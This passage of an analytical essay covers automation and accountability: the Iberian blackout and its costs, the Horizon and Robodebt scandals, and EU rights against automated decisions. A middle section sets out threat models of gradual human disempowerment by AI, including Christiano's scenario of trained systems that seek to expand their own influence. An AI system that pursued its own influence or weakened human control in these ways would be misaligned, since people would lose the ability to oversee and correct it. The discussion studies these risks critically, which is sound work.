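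In 1983, there was also some concern that staff were relying on skills from the days of manual control, which their successors would not have. Those successors now run the control rooms. Two recent failures support the concern only in part, and speed and staff numbers explain both better than lost skill does. NERL's staff still knew how to enter flight plans, but typing is slow and there were too few of them. Spanish control-room staff were in practice, having made over a hundred switching actions on the morning of the blackout, but the cascade was too fast for them.

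Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that happen within seconds, and that engineers should not build a process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The experts who investigated the blackout also recommended more automatic voltage control. This makes sense, although it will give staff less practice at controlling voltage by hand.

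### The cost of slowing down alone

Competition can also discourage companies from adding human control. Suppose an aggregator has 10,000 home batteries that can each discharge at 5 kilowatts, and the wholesale price jumps to A$5,000 per megawatt-hour. The fleet can earn about A$42,000 in ten minutes. If the aggregator waits ten minutes for an employee to approve the discharge, it loses that income, while a faster rival can use the extra money to offer customers a better deal.

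Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to increase as AI gets better at business decisions, to the point where companies that insist on strict human oversight may be unable to compete. The pressure should be weaker where faster decisions earn little. For example, a bank that takes a day to review an account closure probably won't lose many customers to one that takes a second.

A company that slows down alone is at a disadvantage because it bears all the losses from doing so. A rule that slows every company down removes that disadvantage, as the halt in futures trading did during the 2010 flash crash. But such a rule can take years to make, as the one for Australia's household batteries did.

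### What Spain did after the blackout

Spain has shown that people can still take back some control of a highly automated grid. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, can change the market's schedule of power plants where the grid needs it. Since 30 April 2025, two days after the blackout, it has been ordering more conventional plants to run, mainly gas, because they can help control the voltage. Red Eléctrica calls this "reinforced operation".

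This was possible because Spain still had the gas plants and people to run them, Red Eléctrica had the authority to call on them, and there was a way to charge customers for the cost.

Red Eléctrica put the cost of its "reinforced operation" at €666 million from May 2025 to March 2026, according to El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 666 millones el coste de la 'operación reforzada'* (2026). A household on the regulated tariff that used 300 kilowatt-hours a month paid €13.40 towards this over the eleven months, or about 4 cents a day.

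Red Eléctrica has announced several running totals for the cost of reinforced operation, and the differences between them show how the cost changed. The figure for 2025 comes from El Español's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 516 millones el coste de la operación reforzada* (2026). The later figures come from El Periódico, Redeia's *Red Eléctrica presenta una nueva batería de medidas* (2026), Diario de Mallorca's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones el coste de la 'operación reforzada'* (2026) and Europa Press' *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026). Redeia is Red Eléctrica's parent company.

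| Period | Estimated cost | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | €516 million | €65 million |
| January to March 2026 | €150 million | €50 million |
| April 2026 | €45 million | €45 million |
| May to August 2026 | €72 million | €18 million |
| September and October 2026 | Under €8 million | Under €4 million |

On these figures, reinforced operation had almost ended by the autumn. But it belongs to a wider category, technical constraints, which covers all the changes Red Eléctrica makes to the market's schedule to keep the grid safe. Red Eléctrica spent almost €900 million on these changes in September and October, taking the total from €3.1 billion to nearly €4 billion, but attributed less than 1% of the two months' spending to reinforced operation.

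Other constraints may have become more expensive, or Red Eléctrica may now count some plants as normal that it would once have called reinforcement. Outsiders can't easily tell because, as El Periódico pointed out, the company had not explained its method or what it included as of April. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, has also asked for more information about the decisions behind these costs, according to El Español's *La factura eléctrica soporta ya 4.360 millones en sobrecostes por la operación* (2026).

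Other estimates are much higher. The power company Endesa put the cost at about €1.1 billion, but this seems to cover the overall increase in grid services. A group of energy companies, large industrial users and business associations cites €4.75 billion for 2026 up to mid-November, but that includes every service used to operate the grid. Much of this spending is unrelated to the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that technical constraints already cost €2.06 billion in 2024, up from €724 million in 2021, as Spain added wind and solar power.

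Red Eléctrica and the power companies both have an interest in the figures they give. A low estimate makes the operator's decisions look cheap. The power companies can blame the operator for high bills, but they also receive much of the money. In 2025, they charged an average of €165 per megawatt-hour for the extra energy, about two and a half times the average market price.

Consumers paid most of the cost. The 8 million on the regulated tariff paid more as costs rose, while most of the other 20 million are affected when their contracts come up for renewal. Endesa estimated that it had absorbed €230 million, partly because it could not pass the cost on to households with fixed prices. Wind and solar producers lost about €120 million, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026).

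In November 2025, the government asked the CNMC to consider moving some of these costs into network charges. El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026) reports that the CNMC had still not decided a year later. The change could make bills more predictable, but customers would still pay these costs.

The emergency measure has also been hard to end. In April, Red Eléctrica said it would continue until the new rules on voltage control were fully working. By September, 275 renewable plants were helping to control voltage, and the company's head of operations told parliament that conventional plants were now complying very well. She still gave no end date, because national rules did not yet cover rapid changes in voltage within the permitted range.

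### If institutions no longer needed people

Red Eléctrica could change course because it still had workers, conventional plants and customers to charge. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI took over most of what people contribute to the economy and the state. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
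2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. If AI does this work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Loss of influence spreads. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to lobby against laws that protect them.
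6. Eventually, people may be unable to control resources or influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

All of these steps can happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden takeover. The paper's best evidence for the second step comes from governments funded mainly by oil, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond less to them. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive for decades after a government becomes less dependent on its citizens' work.

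Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described parts of this argument earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), which gives two accounts of gradual failure. In the first, machine learning makes society better at getting "what we can measure", which slowly crowds out what people want but can't measure. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can end in a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is closer to the first.

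In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more emphasis on competition. He described a "multipolar" failure, in which many companies and AI systems interact and none of them is in charge. If one company holds back, others take its place, so correcting a single company or system does not change the outcome.

### Who would still be in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues think people's power could become a formality, even though people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and might live well from investments or government payments. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

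Relying on advice doesn't by itself mean losing power, since ministers already depend on civil servants in much the same way. But according to the paper, a minister can question an official, while an AI system's reasoning may be too complex to check, or checkable only with more AI. Whether this happens depends on how well people learn to inspect such systems, which nobody can know yet.

AI could also give people more influence. It could read a household's battery contract, compare it with rival offers and write a complaint, which few people have time to do themselves. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens who can't understand the law without AI have effectively lost the ability to take part independently. This seems too strong, because people who need a lawyer can still be well represented. It matters more whether people can tell if their lawyer or AI is working for them, and can switch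 to another if not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control even when AI systems do what people want, because each system can follow its own instructions correctly while society as a whole moves away from people's wishes. Many of the solar plants involved in the Iberian blackout were also following their instructions.

This reply works well for systems with narrow goals, but less well for an AI that understands its user's wider interests, because such an AI could warn her about the larger problem. Even then, a company that acted alone on the warning could lose business to its rivals. People would have to act together, and AI might help them do that too.

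Governments could make everyone slow down, or tax AI profits and share them out. But Kulveit and colleagues think sharing out the profits could make people dependent in a new way. If most people lived on government payments, the government would have more power over them at a time when it needed them less.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious about the last step. They write that "delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", because people may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They distinguish between handing authority to AI, losing real influence, and losing any realistic way to regain it, and ask for separate evidence of each.

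There is plenty of evidence from today's infrastructure that people hand authority to machines, although much of that software is not AI. There is also some evidence that people lose influence. Uber drivers, for example, could no longer see how the company divided each fare. But Spain is a counterexample to the claim that people can no longer take back control. Red Eléctrica estimates that reinforced operation accounted for about 2% of the electricity system's total costs up to April 2026. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the country could afford it.

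The rest is a forecast. Workers in the United States have received around 60% of national income for over a century, according to figures in Kulveit and colleagues' own paper, so earlier automation did not make human labour unnecessary. The researchers argue that AI will be different because it could replace people in almost any mental task, including the new jobs that automation creates. We can't tell from past figures whether they are right.

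Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. For infrastructure, it would also help to know how much of a service could continue with its main software switched off. When NERL's software failed, its staff could process flight plans at about 7.5% of the normal rate for a busy hour.

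## Why is it hard to show who caused the harm?

Red Eléctrica could order gas plants to run two days after the blackout without settling who had caused it. Somebody who wants compensation can't skip that step. Suppose a restaurant owner in Seville had to throw away €900 of food. To recover the money, she generally has to name a company or public body, show that it did something wrong, and show that this spoiled her food. She faces five obstacles:

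- Many organisations each contributed a part of the failure.
- She can't point to one decision that caused it.
- The companies she might sue hold the evidence.
- She has to prove her case, and they don't have to disprove it.
- €900 would not pay for a lawyer, let alone an expert in grid voltage.

Removing one obstacle may not remove the others. If ten thousand restaurants sue together, they can afford an expert, but the expert still needs the data.

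### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote of the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed. Nissenbaum thought people too readily conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, which leaves nobody with much reason to prevent the next accident.

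One difficulty is that courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. Suppose a grid collapses if it loses more than 2,000 megawatts within a few seconds, and ten owners have each set their relays wrongly, so that each disconnects 250 megawatts too early. The grid loses 2,500 megawatts and collapses. If any one owner had set its relays correctly, the grid would still have lost 2,250 megawatts and collapsed, so every owner can truthfully say that its own mistake made no difference. Courts can deal with this by, for example, holding contributors jointly liable, but the claimant still has to show who contributed.

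The Spanish voltage rules also involved several organisations. Cani Fernández, then president of the regulator, CNMC, described their history to a parliamentary committee in April 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The CNMC asked Red Eléctrica for a proposal in June 2020. Red Eléctrica sent one in 2021, but generating companies replied that their plants lacked the capabilities it required. A pilot project followed in 2022. Red Eléctrica submitted a new version in March 2024. The CNMC planned to approve it in April or May 2025 but did so in June, after the blackout.

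Every step in those five years has an explanation, and it is hard to say which delay a court could call a breach. Fernández told the committee that the delay had left no gap, because the existing rules were sufficient to manage the grid on the day. She led the body that approved the rules, so she had an interest in this view. An opposition MP went through the CNMC's findings one by one and repeatedly asked whether the regulator, Red Eléctrica, the government or all three were responsible.

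Other factors affected how long the restaurant's fridges stayed off. Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* reports that the CNMC called the restoration "swift and effective", but that some power stations in the restart plans were unavailable and several plans dated from 2016 and 2017. If the food would have survived six hours without power but not twelve, the restaurant owner might have a complaint about the restart instead of the collapse.

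### Looking for the first domino

Relays disconnected the solar plants near Badajoz automatically, using settings that the plants' owners or contractors had chosen in advance, perhaps years earlier.

This makes it easy to disagree about where the blackout began. Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, traced it to a solar plant in Badajoz. She didn't name the owner, but people in the industry understood her to mean Iberdrola, which sued Redeia for unfair competition. In February 2026, a Madrid court agreed to hear the case, according to Ara's *Iberdrola's legal battle against Redeia over the massive blackout is reignited* (2026).

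In the parliamentary inquiry into the blackout, a questioner challenged a witness who had treated the 12:03 oscillation as the event that set off the collapse. The questioner argued that a grid should be able to absorb the failure of any single component, and that the Spanish grid did absorb this one after almost five minutes (record of the Congreso de los Diputados). The objection is a good one, because an event can come first without being the reason for the collapse if a sound grid would have recovered from it.

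Red Eléctrica maintains that the blackout would not have happened if the plants required to control voltage had done so. The power companies reply that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few of these plants, distributed them badly and didn't use the resources it had (apd.cat, *Blackout of 28-A*). Both could be right, since the European panel found weaknesses on both sides. But ENTSO-E's chairman, Damien Cortina, called the panel's report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability" and left that to the national authorities (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, 2026).

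In Spain, that mainly means the CNMC. It began opening proceedings on 17 April 2026 and had opened at least 35 a week later, including one against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" infringement, which could bring a fine of up to €60 million (Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*). By September the total had passed 60.

These cases may help the restaurant owner less than she hopes. In a statement of 24 April, the CNMC (2026) said that some of the cases concern conduct on days other than the day of the blackout. It also said that the alleged breaches do not in themselves make any company the cause of the blackout, which it calls "multifactorial". A company could therefore pay a fine for poor voltage control and still deny in a civil court that it caused anyone's loss. However, the CNMC treated Red Eléctrica's alleged breaches as more serious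 than those of the generating companies because they could have harmed the system or third parties, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*.

No blackout fine was final by early December 2026. The regulator, the CNMC, had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to send them to the companies (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). Spanish law caps fines for minor infringements at €600,000. The CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). It had cut Red Eléctrica's 2025 performance bonus by 84% for heavy use of gas plants and forecasting errors, not for causing the blackout (Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica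 por disparar el uso de gas* (2026)).

### The nearest human

People often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, accounts of the accident focused on the errors of the operators or pilots, although the design of the automation had left them with confusing information and little time.

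Elish chose her cases as cautionary tales, so they show how the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens. The Spanish dispute has so far differed from those cases. The main accused are large companies with lawyers and press offices, and they mostly blame one another. The people who ran Britain's post office branches had much less protection.

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed operators ran most of these branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the operator and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. But bugs in Horizon could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data. Horizon was ordinary accounting software and used no AI.

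### Evidence in someone else's hands

To defend themselves, the branch operators needed to show where a false shortfall had come from. They could see their own transactions, but not Fujitsu's log of known errors, and many could not get the full audit data for their branch. They also did not know that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff told some operators that nobody else was having such problems. Someone with records from many branches might have noticed a pattern, but each operator could see only their own branch's records.

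Some of the evidence about the Iberian blackout may not exist. Portuguese and French grid operators sent the expert panel their data on time. But in Spain, ECO News reports, the owners of some plants that had disconnected before the collapse told investigators they had no fault logs, so the panel could not establish why those plants had tripped. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few phasor measurement units for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse. These instruments record voltage and current at many places against a common clock.

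The CNMC has legal powers to demand documents and went through more than 13 gigabytes of them before it opened its cases. The restaurant owner can demand documents only if she brings a claim and persuades a court to order disclosure. She would also need to know what to ask for, which is difficult if she has never heard of a reactive power setting. Even a regulator can lack this knowledge, as Europe's energy regulators do when companies fail to declare their trading algorithms.

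### When the computer gets the benefit of the doubt

English law made the branch operators' position worse. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, shortly before most of the Horizon prosecutions. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant had to find enough evidence to cast doubt on Horizon's reliability, though not to prove that it had failed, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

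Without the presumption that computers work correctly, prosecutors might need an expert witness for every phone record and till receipt, even when nobody seriously doubts them. But the presumption works badly for a large system that its owner keeps changing. Such a system can process millions of transactions correctly and still get the disputed one wrong, and an ordinary user can't tell when it has.

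The burden could be just as heavy in civil claims. Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself in court. In 2007 the judge ruled that he owed the money and ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In December 2019, after 555 operators had sued together and obtained many of the missing records, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024, but in early 2025 the Ministry of Justice was still asking for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption.

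*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, proposed an alternative. A party relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors, security checks and records of changes. Someone relying on a till receipt from a simple machine could easily meet this requirement, while the owner of a system like Horizon would have had to hand over the error log at the start. This seems better than returning to the 1984 rule, under which a witness could often satisfy the court with a routine statement that the computer had worked properly.

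### Debts that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof more directly. From 2016, the government's welfare agency automatically compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. When the reported income didn't match the tax records and the person did not supply other evidence, the program assumed they had earned the total in equal fortnightly amounts.

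For example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. The program spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and concludes that she was earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If, to simplify the real rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight:

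13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

Under Robodebt, a recipient who had reported her income correctly owed nothing, but to show this she had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier and from an employer that might have closed. The agency had the power to ask employers for this information and used to do so, but Robodebt shifted the work to recipients. If somebody moved house and never received the letter, the averaged figure could become a debt by default.

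Post office branch operators never had the evidence they needed. People targeted by Robodebt had often thrown theirs away, because few people expect to have to prove what they earned in one fortnight five years ago.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that an averaged figure alone was not enough to establish a debt. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Once the government had conceded the point, refunds were easy because it knew exactly whom it had charged and how much, whereas it is much harder to work out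 who lost what in a blackout.

Companies also dislike carrying the burden of proof. In its reply to the CNMC's charges, Red Eléctrica (2026) denied any breach and complained that the accusation was so imprecise that it had to prove its own innocence. It also complained that the case file omitted more than fifty reports and documents it had given the regulator. If its account is accurate, the complaint is reasonable, because nobody can answer a charge without knowing what it is. But Red Eléctrica could use its own operating data, engineers and lawyers to respond, whereas the woman in the Robodebt example had only old payslips.

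### Losses too small to litigate

Companies that might have to pay for the blackout estimate the possible civil claims at no more than €1 billion, while some industries and other groups estimate more than €4 billion, according to El Español's *Ganuza se pone manos a la obra en la CNMC* (2026). More than 50 million people lost power, so the claims average roughly €20 to €80 each. Some factories lost far more than that and can afford to sue. Suing doesn't make sense for most households, and the companies expect the litigation to last nearly a decade.

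In Spain, households with losses had to turn to regional consumer authorities and the ordinary courts. Two days after the blackout, Extremadura's consumer office, the Consorcio Extremeño de Información al Consumidor, said that on current information neither people's electricity retailer nor their local network company was responsible. It said it was too early to tell whom they could claim from and advised them to keep all receipts. Customers can also be compensated for poor supply quality, depending on their contracted power and the length of the cut, but the consumer group OCU expected the sum to be minimal (El Mirón de Soria's *OCU recomienda a los consumidores guardar prueba de los daños*).

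Spain has a cheaper route than the courts for ordinary complaints. In 2024, 968,000 customers complained to their electricity company, which agreed with 38% of them. Consumer arbitration boards, which are free, upheld almost 80% of the cases they received, but fewer than 2% of consumers used one, according to the CNMC (2026). People who persist probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so the 80% rate would not apply to everyone. Arbitration can also do little for a customer whose retailer did nothing wrong.

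Automatic payments avoid most of these problems, because the customer doesn't have to prove fault or file a claim. In Portugal, network companies credit customers' bills when power cuts exceed set limits, unless the energy regulator, ERSE, classifies the event as exceptional. The companies asked for this classification after the blackout, and ERSE granted it on 26 May 2026, so 6.4 million customers lost the automatic payment (ECO's *Apagão classificado como “evento excecional”. ERSE rejeita compensações automáticas a clientes* (2026)). ERSE reasoned that such an event was very unlikely, that it began in Spain, and that it was not caused by anything the Portuguese companies did or failed to do (Vieira, *ERSE* (2026)).

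The decision is fair to the network companies, which would otherwise have paid for a failure that began in another country. But it means the scheme covers small, routine cuts and not the largest one in decades. Portuguese customers received €2.1 million for interruptions in 2025, double the 2024 total, according to RTP's *Compensações por interrupções no fornecimento elétrico duplicam para 2,1 milhões em 2025* (2026), and presumably none of it was for the blackout.

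Carla Fernandes, an energy security researcher at Lisbon's Universidade Nova, disputes that the blackout was "exceptional", since similar events happen elsewhere in Europe and could happen again in Portugal. A lawyer for the consumer group DECO wants a European compensation scheme for such cases (Malta (2026), in *Especialista contradiz ERSE. Apagão não foi nem “excecional” nem “raro”*). A common fund could pay people quickly while governments and companies argue about who should refill it.

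Customers can still sue in Portugal or Spain for specific losses. In Portugal, they have three years from when they learn of their right to compensation; Spain has a different limit. If the three years began on the day of the blackout, they end in April 2028. The CNMC's most serious cases in Spain may take 18 months from April 2026, so a claimant in Portugal who waits for its findings could have only about six months left to sue.

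Suing as a group spreads the costs but doesn't remove them. The 555 branch operators settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million in 2019. After legal fees and payments to the firm that had financed the case, they had about £12 million left, or a little over £20,000 each. Some of them had lost their homes. Although they had won on almost every important point, they were offered fuller compensation only through later government schemes.

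### Are algorithms easier to audit than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can be easier to audit than people. A manager who rejects a job applicant may lie about the reason or not know it herself, so a court has to guess from indirect evidence. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the objective and the training data. They can also change one fact about the applicant, run the program again and see whether the decision changes.

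An investigator could test Robodebt by entering records for two people with the same annual income, one who earned it evenly over the year and one who earned it all before claiming benefits. The averaging step treats them identically, although by law their entitlements depend on when they earned the money. This one test exposes the error in every debt that relied on averaging. If hundreds of officials had each made their own mistakes, somebody would have had to reopen the files one by one.

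The paper is about discrimination and does not claim that algorithms are transparent by default. Its argument depends on rules that make organisations keep the data and the program, and let others examine them. Neither condition was met for the people accused on the basis of Horizon's records. Horizon's error log was useful evidence all along, but it helped them only when a court case revealed it. Until then, a human bookkeeper would have been easier to challenge, because a defence lawyer can question a bookkeeper.

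Investigators also need different records for different kinds of failure. For a decision about one person, they may need only the input, the version of the program and its settings. An AI agent based on a language model can give a different answer to the same request, so its operator would have to log what it did. To trace a cascade, investigators need records from every machine involved, timed by clocks that agree. During the blackout, plants in five provinces disconnected within about two seconds. If two plants' clocks differ by one second, their logs may not show which plant disconnected first.

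Operators decide much of what their machines record, and when the claimant has to prove the case, a missing log usually helps whoever should have kept it. EU product liability law lets courts order disclosure, but they can't order a company to produce a record it never made. A relay is about the simplest automated decision system in this field, and anyone could check its settings against a voltage reading, but nobody can do that for the Spanish plants without fault logs.

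## Which automated decisions can a person contest in law?

When a program blocks a driver's account, he knows which company did it and when, so he doesn't have to trace a cascade. EU law gives its strongest rights to people in his position. The table compares his case with those of a woman denied a bank loan because of her credit score and a family that loses electricity when relays disconnect power plants elsewhere on the grid.

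| Right under EU law | Driver | Loan applicant | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation of the decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compensation from the maker of a defective product | No | No | Only for injury, damaged property or lost data |

Every "yes" has conditions, and the driver's case shows most of them.

### The parts of Article 22

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. A lawyer would check it in this order:

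1. Is there a decision about a person that uses personal data? Deactivating a driver is one. A protection relay uses no data about the families further down the line, so the family's case ends here.
2. Did a machine make the decision alone? Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". It doesn't apply if an employee with the authority to decide otherwise really considered the case.
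3. Does the decision have a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or a similarly significant one? National Law Review gives lost income, a refusal of credit or insurance, a rejected job application and exclusion from an important service as examples.
4. Does an exception apply? A company may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
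5. Are there safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards of its own, which may be different ones.

The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban on such decisions that applies whether or not anyone objects, even though its wording, a right "not to be subject to" them, sounds like something the driver has to claim. This helps people who don't know the rule exists. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

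The safeguards can also be slow. The GDPR gives a company a month to answer a request, and two more if the request is complex. A driver who depends on each week's earnings may have found other work before the company answers.

### The Uber fine

In 2020, the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) complained about Uber to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains.

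The complaint led to three fines against Uber. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly about their data. The second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data outside the EU without enough protection. The third, €824.99 million in August 2026, was for automated decisions.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as apparently taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority found that nobody at Uber assessed these cases before the software acted, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the decisions worked. In its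 statement, quoted at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), the authority also said that Uber had since stopped the violations.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

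The figure of 126 drivers covers one year out of about five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but this overstates the amount per person affected. The authority has not published a total. It also based the fine on Uber's size, because the GDPR requires fines to deter. The maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the fine could have been up to €1.78 billion.

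The length of the suspensions may matter more on appeal. A court might not consider it a significant effect if Uber blocks a driver for an hour, because the driver loses little, but a driver blocked for three weeks loses most of a month's income. The argument that drivers could dispute a suspension afterwards is weaker, because a company can rely on that safeguard only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

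Uber has appealed, and it is also still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled in court or were being challenged.

### What the drivers received

The drivers appear to have received nothing from the three fines so far, because a fine goes to the state, not to the people who complained. PersonalData.IO, the Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, mentions no payment to them in its press release, *Uber sanctionnée d’une amende de 825 millions d’euros par l’autorité néerlandaise* (2026). The group's founder told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

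The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, but they have to prove a breach, a loss, and a causal link between the two. Suppose Uber suspended a driver for two weeks because it suspected him of taking a detour. If he takes home €700 a week, he lost up to €1,400. The fine, if it survives the appeal, would help him prove the breach. But Uber could argue that an employee reviewing the case would also have suspended him, so the lack of human review caused no loss. To rebut this, he might need the trip record and perhaps proof that the usual road was closed that day.

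The Dutch authority gives the number of drivers as 171. If each had lost €1,400, their losses would total about €240,000, or 0.03% of the fine. Drivers whom Uber removed permanently could have lost far more, but the size of the fine would still have little relation to the drivers' losses.

Drivers who went to court themselves have done better, at least in the rulings they won. An Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate five British drivers and one Dutch driver (Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*). Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. In a separate case in 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties to drivers it had fired, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023)).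 The case concerned two drivers, and the penalty was for disobeying an earlier court order to give them information, so the amount does not reflect what they had lost.

Worker Info Exchange International has filed a larger claim, a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, arguing that Uber's dynamic pay and its allocation of trips are also automated decisions under Article 22. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that the claimants' economists estimate an average loss of £5,300 a year for affected UK drivers and €7,500 for Dutch ones. The legal question is difficult because losing £2 on one trip is hardly significant, but losing it on thousands of trips is, and Article 22 has no rule for adding decisions together.

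### The score behind a refusal

The loan applicant has a different problem, because two companies share the decision. A credit bureau calculates her score and a bank refuses the loan. The bureau can argue that it only supplied information. If an employee at the bank signed the refusal, the bank can argue that its decision was not automated. If both arguments succeed, she could have no rights against either company.

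In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees, carries out or ends a contract. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

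The ruling closes the gap between the two companies, but the Court set no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with a low score clearly relies on the score. If the bank's staff approve 300 of those applicants after reading their bank statements, the bureau has a much better defence.

It also matters whom she can ask, because an employee at the bureau can correct the score but can't grant the loan. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, she can ask the lender for an explanation, give her side and request a human review of the decision if the lender used automated processing to assess her credit. These rights apply even if a person made the final decision, so she no longer has to prove that it was fully automated.

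Authorities have since used Article 22 against other automated checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### An explanation she can use

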